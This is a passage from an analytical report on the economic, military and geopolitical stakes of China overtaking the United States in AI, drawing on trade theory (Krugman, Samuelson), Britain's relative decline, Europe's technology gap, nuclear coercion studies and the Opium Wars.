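To turn customers into influence, China would also need them to find its systems hard to replace, and it would need to want something their governments would otherwise refuse. Market share is therefore a poor measure of power. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. But if Huawei's engineers run the data centre that holds the ministry's records, China has more opportunity to spy on it or put pressure on it. David Sacks overlooked these differences when he was the White House's AI adviser.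 In a remark that Kahl and Mitre quote, he said that America would be winning if 80 per cent of the world used American AI technology and losing if 80 per cent used China's.

Ding adds that few systems are purely American or purely Chinese. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also used to offer a version of a DeepSeek model with extra training to remove the censorship, which shows that a Chinese model does not have to spread Chinese politics.

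Kahl and Mitre fear that China will export digital authoritarianism along with its technology. Ding answers by citing Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who study internet governance. American officials once expected the internet to make China, Russia and Iran freer, but it did not. Yoo and Mueller see just as little reason to expect Chinese infrastructure to make other governments repressive, unless those governments already want to be. Anthropic claims that Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, which could be true even if the technology never turned a democracy into a dictatorship. The people living under those autocrats would be harmed whether or not the United States lost influence.

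Technical standards are the rules that let products from different companies work together, or that define how to test them for safety. A company whose design becomes the standard gets a head start and may collect fees from its competitors. Its government may also prefer a design that makes monitoring easier. Anthropic believes that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape these rules. The European Union may be a counterexample, because none of its companies makes the best models, but foreign developers adapt their products to its laws so they can sell to its 450 million people. A country that fell behind in AI but remained a large market would keep some influence over the rules, while a small country would have had little to begin with.

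### Who bears the loss?

A government that loses power abroad has fewer options in a crisis and less influence over other governments, but its citizens may hardly notice. If China became able to keep the American navy out of the South China Sea, an American president would lose a good deal of that power, while a nurse in Ohio might have the same income and be as safe as before. But a fisherman in the Philippines could lose the waters he works in, and the people of Taiwan could lose their right to choose a government.

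Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, and other American advocates of "restraint" argue that the United States should give up many of its distant commitments anyway. They think two oceans, friendly neighbours and a nuclear deterrent would keep it safe, and that it would save money and avoid other people's wars. Goldstein and Salib's conclusion supports their argument. If the country behind can still defend its territory, and its citizens care mainly about that, they lose little when it can no longer police the globe.

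Defenders of the commitments reply that these promises prevent larger wars. A promise to protect Japan makes an attack on it less likely, and makes Japan less likely to acquire nuclear weapons that would alarm its neighbours. Americans would also suffer from a war they stayed out of. In their report, the intelligence agencies warn that a conflict over Taiwan would disrupt technology supply chains and shake world markets even if the United States did not intervene, according to Particle News' *US Intelligence*.

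We can combine both arguments in one calculation, with invented numbers. Suppose a commitment costs citizens 1 per cent of their income each year in military spending. A war in the region would cost them 20 per cent of a year's income if their country stayed out and 60 per cent if it fought. While the country leads in AI, the commitment keeps the chance of war to 1 per cent a year. If the country falls behind, the commitment deters less well and the chance rises to 3 per cent. Without the commitment, the chance is 10 per cent.

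| Policy | Chance of war each year | Average yearly cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the commitment, ahead in AI | 1% | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6% |
| Keep the commitment, behind in AI | 3% | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8% |
| Give up the commitment | 10% | 2% |

With these numbers, the commitment is worth having while the country is ahead. Once it has fallen behind, its citizens would be better off giving the commitment up, and they would then be only 0.4 per cent of their income worse off than when they led. But if giving it up raised the chance of war to 20 per cent, doing so would cost them 4 per cent, and they should keep it even when behind. The two camps disagree mainly about how much giving it up would raise the chance of war, which is very hard to estimate because nobody can count the wars that a commitment has prevented.

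The calculation leaves out anything that Americans think they owe to the Taiwanese or the Japanese. It also treats the commitment as something the protector can drop when it becomes too burdensome, which the ally can't do. In the example, the yearly chance of a war on the ally's own territory rises to 3 per cent when the protector falls behind, and to 10 per cent if the protector then leaves.

Giving up distant commitments would not necessarily stop hacking. A country that brought all its troops home would still have hospitals and power stations connected to the internet. China would have less reason to prepare attacks on American power grids if it did not expect to fight the United States over Taiwan, but it would still have reason to steal commercial and political secrets. Ordinary people would bear much of this loss directly, through cancelled surgeries, power cuts and stolen records.

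## Does a rival's economic lead make a country poorer?

The nurse in Ohio could keep her income even if the American navy had to leave the South China Sea, but she might lose it if Chinese companies with better AI took over the industries in which America now leads. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the plan's premise as a race with a single finish line and overwhelming economic and military advantages for whoever crosses it. Americans expected something similar of Japan in the early 1990s, and economists have argued ever since about whether one country's success can make another poorer.

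### Countries are not companies

Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, attacked the idea, voiced by President Clinton, that each nation is like a big corporation competing in a global marketplace. Pepsi's success mostly comes at Coca-Cola's expense, because Coca-Cola's workers buy hardly any Pepsi. But Japan and the United States were each other's customers and suppliers, so Americans could gain when Japanese goods became better or cheaper. Countries also sell mainly to their own residents. American exports were only 10 per cent of the economy, whereas General Motors sold almost all its cars to people who didn't work there.

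Krugman accepted that a rival could, in theory, hurt a country. If American firms had to keep cutting their prices to sell abroad, Americans would have to export more to pay for the same imports. Economists call this a decline in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. To find out whether such a decline had hurt Americans, Krugman compared two official statistics. Real gross national product (GNP) measures what Americans produce. "Command GNP" values exports by the imports they pay for, so it measures what Americans can buy. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, command GNP would grow more slowly than real GNP.

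From 1959 to 1973, American production per hour worked grew by 1.85 per cent a year and purchasing power by 1.87 per cent. From 1973 to 1990, they grew by 0.73 and 0.65 per cent a year. Worse terms of trade therefore reduced the growth of Americans' purchasing power by about 0.08 percentage points a year in the second period, or less than 1.5 per cent over 17 years, and higher oil prices probably explain some of that. The slowdown in American productivity growth had a far larger effect. If production per hour had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have been about a fifth higher by 1990.

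Krugman also checked a claim by the economist Lester Thurow, who blamed trade deficits for a 6 per cent fall in American wages. Thurow said the deficits had pushed a million people out of manufacturing and into service jobs, and manufacturing jobs paid 30 per cent more. But America had well over 100 million workers, so that shift would reduce the average wage by less than 0.3 per cent, a twentieth of the fall.

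These figures show that foreign competition had done little harm by 1990, but they don't show that it never could. Krugman's test can also miss such harm. If an industry with fast-growing productivity moves abroad, or starts there in the first place, the country without it has slower productivity growth at home. The test would count that as a domestic failure even if a foreign rival had caused it.

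*The ‘dangerous obsession’ with cost competitiveness* makes a different objection, that policy-makers never understood the term quite as Krugman assumed. But his distinction between living standards and rank is useful whatever policy-makers meant by competitiveness. He agreed that faster growth in Japan would reduce America's status and power, but not that it would reduce what Americans could buy.

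### How a rival's progress can cause a loss

Ten years later, the economist Paul Samuelson showed that the loss Krugman had considered unlikely could be large and permanent. Other economists had told the public that when trade changes, a country's winners always gain more than its losers lose. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, Samuelson (2004) called this "dead wrong" and gave a numerical example.

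There are two goods, software and clothing, which Samuelson simply numbers 1 and 2. The United States has 100 workers, and each can make 2 units of software or 0.5 units of clothing. China has 1,000 workers, and each can make 0.05 units of software or 0.2 units of clothing. Everybody spends half their income on each good.

If the countries don't trade, each puts half its workers into each industry, and Americans have 100 units of software and 25 of clothing. An American worker can make 40 times as much software as a Chinese worker, but only 2.5 times as much clothing. To make one unit of clothing, America gives up 4 units of software, while China gives up only a quarter of a unit. So when trade begins, America makes only software and China only clothing, 200 units of each. Because people spend equally on the two goods, one unit of software trades for one unit of clothing, and each country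 ends up with 100 units of both.

Samuelson then lets China improve in two ways. In one case, a Chinese worker's clothing output rises from 0.2 to 0.8. In the other, clothing output stays at 0.2 but software output rises from 0.05 to 0.8. The last two columns of the table show each country's total real income, measured as the square root of the product of its consumption of the two goods.

| Situation | US software | US clothing | US income | China's income |
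|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Trade | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| China improves at clothing | 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| China improves at software | 100 | 25 | 50 | 200 |

When China improves at clothing, which it already exports, Americans get four times as much clothing for the same software. When China improves at software, a Chinese worker has to give up 4 units of software to make a unit of clothing, just as an American worker does. Neither country can then gain from trading with the other, so trade stops and America loses all its earlier gains. American workers are as productive as before and all employed, but they can buy only half as much.

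China never takes the lead in this example. Even after its software industry improves, a Chinese worker makes less than half as much software as an American, and the average American is still two and a half times as rich. America loses because China becomes more like it, so a country could suffer this loss while staying ahead in every industry. The loss also doesn't require hostility. China's income doubles whichever industry improves, so the Chinese have no reason to prefer the improvement that hurts Americans.

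In a milder version, Samuelson adds a third good that both countries make at first. China's productivity in it doubles, to a fifth of America's, and America stops making it and buys it from China instead. Trade grows this time and the world's income rises by 19 per cent, but America's falls by 20.6 per cent. America loses because Chinese workers leave the clothing industry to make the third good, and clothing doubles in price. Americans give up as much software to get the third good as they did before.

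### Why the loss has a floor

In Samuelson's model, the most a country can lose from a rival's progress is what it had gained from trade. American workers can still make everything they could make before, so if foreigners offer them bad terms, they can refuse and produce 100 units of software and 25 of clothing for themselves. In the three-good version, America's income is 33.3 without trade, 52.9 with trade, and 42 with trade after China improves, so China's progress takes away a little more than half of America's gain from trade.

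Samuelson's losses are so large because trade doubles America's income in his main example. Real gains from trade seem to be much smaller. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) uses a model of 75 countries, in which the median country gains 4.5 per cent from trading with the rest of the world, with a range of 0.5 to 12.2 per cent. For the United States, a 2018 review by the economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare gives estimates between 2 and 8 per cent of GDP. If these are right, foreign progress could cost Americans a few per cent of their income in this way, but not a fifth or a half.

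The model's floor holds only if America can return to making clothing as efficiently as it did before trade began. In practice, the factories would have closed and the skilled workers would have retired. If each American could at first make only 0.3 units of clothing instead of 0.5, a self-sufficient America would make 15 units instead of 25, and the floor would drop from 50 to about 39. Some industries are even harder to re-enter because the largest producer has the lowest costs. Ralph Gomory and William Baumol studied such industries in a 2000 book, and Samuelson notes that they reached conclusions similar to his.

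Nobody in the model earns a lasting profit, because competition pushes prices down to costs. Samuelson deliberately leaves out temporary profits from patents and from knowledge that rivals lack. A country that leads in AI may earn a great deal from these sources, and would lose that income along with its lead. Samuelson also assumes that trade never stops for political reasons, so the model doesn't cover a supplier that uses a customer's dependence to coerce the customer.

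Samuelson warned that a democracy defending itself against such a loss might often end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot", and he did not conclude that America should put up tariffs. In the three-good version, China's improvement leaves America worse off than before, but America would be poorer still if it stopped trading.

### What China's growth did to other countries

China's rise is the best available test of Samuelson's theory, since no other large economy has changed so much in so short a time. Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, estimated how much productivity grew in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007. They used these estimates in a model of the world economy to calculate what would have happened if nothing else had changed. China's real income more than tripled. The effects on real income in the other large economies ranged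 from a loss of 0.2 per cent to a gain of 0.2 per cent over the 12 years.

The effects were small partly because other countries bought little from China. In 2007 Chinese goods accounted for only 1.3 per cent of their total spending on average, so changes in Chinese prices could have little effect on their households. China's progress also wasn't concentrated in the industries where it would have hurt others most. Unlike Samuelson's model, this one allows profits to move between countries, and the total effect was still tiny. However, the estimates are sensitive to the method. In a September 2011 draft, Hsieh and Ossa (2011) had estimated effects on individual regions ranging from a loss of 1.2 per cent to a gain of 3.6 per cent.

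Di Giovanni and colleagues tested Samuelson's fear by comparing two ways Chinese productivity could grow by another 14 per cent on average. If every industry improved equally, other countries gained 0.01 per cent of their income on average. If China caught up most in the industries where it was weakest, which Samuelson feared would hurt rich countries, the average gain was 0.42 per cent. Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gained 0.17 per cent on average, and the worst-affected member lost 0.07 per cent.

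Samuelson's result fails here because his model has only two countries. Many countries make clothing well, so China adds little by getting better at it. Most of the world gains when China gets better at making computers or precision instruments, because few countries make them well. Even a country that makes such things itself is only one of several suppliers, so China's similarity to that country matters less than its similarity to the rest of the world.

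Frontier AI is even scarcer than precision instruments. By this reasoning, most countries should welcome a second supplier, whether or not it overtakes the first. The United States may be the exception, because it is nearly the only other supplier, as it was in Samuelson's example.

Some countries did lose from China's entry into world trade. Di Giovanni and colleagues compared the actual world economy with one in which China didn't trade at all. Trade with China made the average country 0.13 per cent richer and the United States 0.11 per cent richer, or $88 a year for a household with an income of $80,000. Nine of the 75 countries were poorer, with the largest losses in Honduras (0.27 per cent) and El Salvador (0.21 per cent). Most of the losers made textiles and clothing, as China did. None of them had led the world in anything comparable, so another country's rise can hurt a country that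 never had a lead.

### Losses that a national average hides

A gain of $88 per household doesn't show how the gains and losses were divided. Samuelson calls the lack of attention to this division his own most important omission, because his model treats all workers in a country as identical. He complains that economists defend trade by pointing out that the winners could compensate the losers, without checking whether they do.

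In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some had specialised in goods that China began to export, such as furniture and toys. To separate the effect of Chinese progress from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries to gauge what China had become good at. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and average weekly earnings fell by about 0.75 per cent. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period.

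In a later paper, the same economists found that the damage had lasted. The growth in Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but the most exposed places still had lower employment and lower income per head in 2019. Many people had neither found comparable work nor moved away.

This is consistent with the small national gains in the trade models. Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured how much worse the exposed places did than others, so their method can't reveal a benefit that everybody shared, such as cheaper furniture. A country can gain slightly overall while a town in North Carolina suffers a serious loss. If a Chinese lead in AI took business from American software companies, Seattle could suffer a similar loss while software users elsewhere paid less.

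AI may cause similar losses whichever country leads. Samuelson compared outsourcing to immigration, because a call centre in Bombay puts the same pressure on a worker in South Dakota as a large number of new arrivals would. An AI system that answers the phone also puts that pressure on the worker, whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. A country could therefore keep its lead in AI while the technology made many of its people poorer.

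### Britain after it was overtaken

Britain lost its industrial lead but kept getting richer. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, its share of the world's manufacturing fell from 23 per cent in 1880 to 14 per cent in 1913, while America's rose from 15 to 32 per cent. Angus Maddison estimates that British income per head grew by about half between 1870 and 1913, and that by 1973 it was nearly four times its 1870 level. Britain's fastest sustained growth came between 1950 and 1973, long after it had ceased to be the leading economy and while it was losing the rest of its empire.

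Both kinds of progress in Samuelson's example affected Britain. American farmers, railways and steamships made grain cheaper, and the price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Workers in the cities could afford more food, while landowners and farm workers lost income. Meanwhile, American and German companies became better at making steel, machinery and chemicals, which Britain had been exporting. Samuelson cites the American advance into Victorian Britain's markets as a historical case. He thinks a leader in this position usually keeps growing, but more slowly because of its imitators.

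Nobody knows how strong that head wind was, because nobody knows how rich Britain would have become if America had not industrialised. Britain would have had less competition, but it would have paid more for food, earned less on its large investments in American railways, and had no American inventions to copy. Historians also blame Britain's slow growth on poor technical training, weak management and the cost of two world wars, and most of these would have hurt it even without an American rival.

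Britain's experience is therefore good evidence against the prediction that a country becomes poor when another overtakes it. It is weaker evidence that being overtaken does no economic harm, because British income per head went from about 30 per cent above America's in 1870 to about 30 per cent below it a century later, and some of that change may have been avoidable.

### Europe without a technology industry

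In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. According to the report, output per hour in the European Union rose from 22 per cent of the American level in 1945 to 95 per cent in 1995, but had fallen below 80 per cent by 2024. Since 2000, real disposable income per head had grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU.

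Draghi attributes most of the gap to digital technology. Europe largely missed the first wave of internet companies, and only four of the world's 50 largest technology firms are European. Outside the main information technology industries, European productivity grew about as fast as America's between 2000 and 2019. He fears that Europe will miss AI too, and calls for extra investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year.

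Europeans did not become poorer in absolute terms during this period, and they use American search engines and phones every day. Whether they are materially worse off depends on what we compare their situation with. They would probably be richer if Europe had built its own Google and Nvidia, but almost certainly poorer if nobody had built such companies. So Europe lost out by failing to lead, but America's success hurt it only to the extent that American companies kept European ones from growing.

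That exception may be important. Search engines and online marketplaces improve as more people use them, so the companies that grew first were hard to displace. Krugman's test doesn't account for this. If the fastest-growing industry had room for only a few winners, America's early success made Europe's less likely, even though Europe's slow productivity growth looks like its own failure. Draghi's figures can't separate this effect from Europe's other handicaps, such as fragmented markets and a shortage of capital for young companies.

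Slow use of the technology would have hurt Europe even if Google had been European, because a German insurer that kept its records on paper would still not have benefited. Jeffrey Ding argued that adopting machine tools mattered more than inventing them, and the same may be true of AI.

### Does being first pay?

So far the gains and losses have come through trade and technology. A dominant country might also gain from dominance itself, because investors feel safe there, allies grant it favours, or it writes rules that suit its companies.

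The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Robert Jervis disagreed about this in the journal *International Security* in 1993. Huntington believed that a world without American primacy would have more violence and disorder, and less democracy and economic growth. He was especially worried about Japan, and accused economists of overlooking that economic activity produces power as well as well-being. Jervis asked whether primacy was worth the effort. He argued that in the past, a great power that fell behind might lose a war to its rival. But if the United States and Japan were no longer going to fight each other, he thought it was unclear what Americans would gain by staying ahead.

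Japan's economy stagnated soon afterwards, so nobody found out how much Japanese primacy would have hurt the United States. Jervis's argument applies less well to China than it did to Japan, because a war between China and the United States is a real possibility. But the argument suggests that much of the value of being first is protection against war. The calculation about distant commitments already includes that protection, so it would be a mistake to count it again as an economic benefit.

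In their 2013 defense of America's global role, *Don't Come Home, America*, Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth argued that American alliances keep trade routes open and regions stable, and that Washington can use its allies' need for protection to get better economic terms. For example, in 1967, when the United States was considering bringing troops home from West Germany, the head of the German central bank assured the Americans in writing that the bank would not exchange its dollars for gold, which helped to support the dollar.

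In the same year as their article, Daniel Drezner examined the evidence for such benefits in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*. He found little sign that private investors put their money in a country because it has the strongest army. Allies did sometimes transfer resources to their protector, but this was clearer during the Cold War than afterwards, when the United States had no rival and its allies had less to fear. Drezner found the best evidence for a third benefit, the stability that lets everybody trade, but he thought military strength played only a supporting part in it.

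The gains that economists can measure are modest. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2009 that the United States gained between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent of GDP a year from the dollar's role as the world's main currency. The country spends about 3 per cent of GDP on its armed forces, although it would spend some of that even if it did not aim to be first. This comparison leaves out any wars or trade collapses that American protection prevented.

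Drezner's findings fit Baldwin's view that strength in one field is rarely much use in another. But they also suggest that if the world again divides into two camps, allies that fear China may pay more for American protection. An American lead in military AI could make that protection worth more. The United States would have to profit from a lead in commercial AI in the usual way, through sales and higher productivity.

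### Who keeps the profits from AI?

The measured effects of China's growth were small because other countries spent so little on Chinese goods. But if foreign AI systems did much of a country's office work, payments for them might reach 10 per cent of its spending, compared with 1.3 per cent for Chinese goods. A 20 per cent rise in the price of those systems would then cost the country about 2 per cent of its income, several times more than any large economy lost in Hsieh and Ossa's estimates.

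How much a country loses would also depend on whether the leading developer can charge far more than its costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans pay 5 per cent of their national income for AI and that running the systems costs 2 per cent, leaving 3 per cent as profit.

| Supplier | What Americans pay | Profit that stays in America | Net cost to America |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | 5% | 3% | 2% |
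| One Chinese company | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Many companies running an open model | 2% | 0% | 2% |

If a single Chinese company replaces a single American one, America loses 3 per cent of its income. If an open model instead drives prices down to cost, Americans as a whole pay the same net amount as they did under the American monopoly, wherever the model was made, because American users gain what American shareholders lose. The table leaves out profits from customers abroad, which America would lose in either case. A country that has never had a leading AI company pays 5 per cent of its income under either monopoly and 2 per cent with an open model, so it should care much more about competition than about who leads.

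Open models have another advantage that Samuelson's example doesn't cover. When China becomes better at making clothing, Americans can buy the clothing but don't become better at making it. But as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models, American companies can use them in their own products, as the start-up Polsia did. This raises their own productivity, which Krugman found matters most for living standards.

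If China led in models, it would not necessarily get all the profits either. Companies that run models for customers also earn money, and American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Foreign Affairs. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in one year with Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years. An American data centre could therefore earn a good deal by running Chinese models, as long as customers could not run them more cheaply elsewhere.

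All that spending could also become a burden. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls America's advantage in capital overwhelming, but notes that the productivity gains needed to justify the investment had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. If cheap open models kept profits low, American investors might lose much of their money while companies around the world benefited from the low prices. The bank also expects a company's success to depend increasingly on which country leads in AI. That may be true of companies that sell AI, but for a hospital or a supermarket, getting a good system at a low price matters more, and a Chinese lead might help with that.

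*What if China Wins the AI Race?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, discusses how the United States could do well in second place. It recommends that American companies put a layer of software between their products and the underlying model, so that they can switch quickly if the model gets worse, becomes unavailable or falls behind a rival. Common technical standards would make switching even easier. Easy switching would also weaken a monopolist, since a customer who can leave within a week won't pay the 5 per cent in the example.

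The essay warns that Chinese models could give wrong or slanted answers, expose private data, or stop working and paralyse whole industries. Even so, it argues that American hospitals should use a Chinese system if it diagnosed illnesses far more accurately than any American one. They should first disguise or remove patients' details where they can. They could also compare the system's answers with those of a weaker model that they trust, and warn the doctor when the two disagree. Such checks take time and money, so the essay recommends starting with the uses in which a bad answer does most harm, such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control. A country in second place would have to subtract these costs from whatever it saved by using the better model, but it could lose more by refusing to use the model at all. The worst outcome the essay considers is an American AI industry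 that has fallen behind and can't build on Chinese models either.

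## Do dominant countries leave their power unused?

American hospitals that relied on a Chinese AI system would have much less to fear if they could be sure Beijing would never tamper with it or switch it off. Sceptics who say a rival's lead is harmless until the rival uses it often assume the rival probably won't. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 seems to support them, since the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor won many concessions from it.

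### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States did use the bomb when it was at war. It tested its first one on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within four weeks. It held back only after Japan surrendered. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen similarly thinks the race for the bomb mattered in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much difference coming second, third or fourth made in the Cold War.

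Some Americans wanted to exploit the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy the capacity of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons. President Truman instead offered the Baruch Plan in June 1946, under which an international authority would control atomic energy everywhere and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

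American officials also hoped that the bomb would win concessions without an open threat. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded almost nothing. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. The planes he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted another ten months.

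Meanwhile, Stalin helped communists take power across eastern Europe and hurried to build his own atomic bomb, which his scientists tested in August 1949. He told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "those with weak nerves". He may have been bluffing, since he withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and never shot down the planes supplying Berlin. Nobody knows what he would have done if the Americans had had no bomb.

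The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time, because the CIA's best guess in July 1949 was that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. Many of them also believed a surprise attack would be wrong.

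The monopoly years are therefore poor evidence about what a country would do if it could win with few losses. The early 1950s are better evidence. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. That September President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the Americans to start a war at the best available moment. His government ruled out preventive war the following year. The United States still had plenty to lose, since Soviet forces could have devastated its European allies, but it showed restraint while holding a very large advantage.

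### Do nuclear threats work?

A country could get its way without using its nuclear weapons, by threatening to use them or just by having them. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to measure how often this happens in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and developed the work in a later book chapter, *Standoffs*. They examined 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as a success only if the target complied with every demand and the challenger used no force.

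| Measure | Nuclear challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Predicted success, with other factors held equal | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear challengers) |

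The difference in predicted success is not statistically significant, so Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude only that nuclear weapons don't help a challenger. They argue that most challengers want to take something, such as a town or a canal, and a nuclear attack might destroy it. Nuclear weapons are better for punishing, but a country that used them this way could face sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and few demands are worth that risk. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1956 but couldn't threaten Egypt into reopening the Suez Canal. The United States had thousands in 1979 but couldn't make Iran release the hostages from the US embassy in Tehran.

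Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents. His theory starts from brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. In an earlier example, a country that would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war could accept a 5 per cent risk of war to defend an ally worth 50. If a larger arsenal could destroy enough of the enemy's weapons to cut that loss to 500, the country could accept a 10 per cent risk, so it should win more often. Kroenig tested this on 20 crises from an established database and found that the side with more nuclear weapons did tend to win.

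Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the superior side had won only ten of the 20 crises, no better than tossing a coin. This comparison is misleading, because eight of the other ten had no winner. The inferior side won the remaining two, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and Angola in 1975. If we leave out the Suez crisis, in which both superpowers counted as winners, the superior side won nine of the 11 crises with a winner. Coin tosses would produce a result at least that good only about 3 per cent of the time. However, 11 crises is a small sample, and several involved the same two countries.

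Their criticism of what Kroenig counted as a victory is more convincing. In 1964 Belgian paratroopers used American planes to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database records this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, which had denounced the rescue, although neither country had threatened the other. About 85 per cent of the crises in the database contain no coercive threat. Some of the other victories were successes for deterrence. Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American win, for example, presumably because China did not attack the island.

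In an online exchange, Kroenig (2013) criticized Sechser's list in turn. He objected that it was new and that other scholars had not yet tested it. He also found its results strange, because hardly anything predicted whether a threat would work, and in some of the statistical models countries with weaker conventional forces made more successful threats. He thought this pointed to a fault in the list. He also complained that Sechser and Fuhrmann ignored decades of work on how brinkmanship can make nuclear threats believable. In the later chapter, they answer that leaders rarely try brinkmanship because they dislike losing control.

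Both sides' data miss some relevant cases, such as when a weak country gives way before anyone threatens it. *Standoffs* uses a statistical model to allow for this and finds no change in the result. It also finds that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands were over territory or leadership, against 72 per cent of other states' demands, so nuclear states weren't failing because they asked for more important things. But these figures can't count concessions that nobody demanded. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* add that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could also distort the comparison between nuclear and other states.

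*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* argues that countries with far fewer nuclear weapons than their opponent usually give in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would threaten their existence. Those that do enter a crisis are therefore unusually determined, and superiority doesn't help against them. It helps only when the two arsenals are similar in size. If this is right, crises should be rarer when one side is well ahead, but *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* found no such effect between nuclear-armed opponents.

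Downes and Glaser put the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), an earlier draft of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. The later version distinguishes crises that a country could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. Governments enter an avoidable crisis knowing roughly what weapons the other side has, so the balance of weapons has already influenced who takes part. That balance should matter more when a threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945, which had gone to war with the United States long before the atomic bomb existed. A sudden breakthrough in AI might likewise leave a country committed to a dispute it would have avoided had it known the breakthrough was coming.

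Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is more useful for thinking about AI than their percentages. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion because they can't seize things and the consequences of using them are too severe for the user. A fleet of drones that captured an island with few casualties would overcome the first limitation, and a cyberattack that closed a port for a day might avoid such severe consequences. The better an AI system is at doing limited and deniable harm, the less rivals should count on its owner to show the restraint that nuclear states have shown.

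### Britain and the Qing empire

Britain had a usable military advantage over China in the nineteenth century. In 1793 a British envoy, Lord Macartney, asked the Qianlong emperor to open more ports to trade. The emperor refused, and Britain accepted this. When the Qing official Lin Zexu destroyed more than 20,000 chests of British merchants' opium in 1839, Britain sent a fleet. By then it had steamships, which could tow sailing warships up rivers and attack without waiting for the wind.

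Britain could have decided not to fight. In April 1840 the House of Commons rejected, by only 271 votes to 262, a motion criticising the government's conduct towards China. But the war cost Britain little, and China could not retaliate against London. Under the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars. Further agreements limited its tariffs, and it did not regain full control of them for nearly 90 years. Britain and France fought China again from 1856 to 1860, burned the emperor's Summer Palace, and made China open more ports and legalise the opium trade.

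Britain did not try to rule China, and the Qing dynasty survived until 1912. In this report's terms, China's loss was mostly bounded, although it included many thousands of deaths and much of the country's independence. The wars also show that a government can appear to accept a refusal for decades and then stop accepting it once it has better weapons, so a prediction based on Britain's conduct in 1793 would have been wrong by 1840.

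Britain had steam power and Qing China did not, a much larger gap than today's gap of months in AI. Qing China also had no nuclear weapons. The economic weapons of the past few years are a closer comparison for a nuclear power that fell slightly behind in AI.

### Chips, rare earths and models

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how trade can produce such weapons. Companies build networks to save money, and the networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new member wants to join where the others already are. A government with a hub on its territory can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials traced terrorists' money using records from SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment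 messages. In 2012, after pressure from Washington, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under European sanctions.

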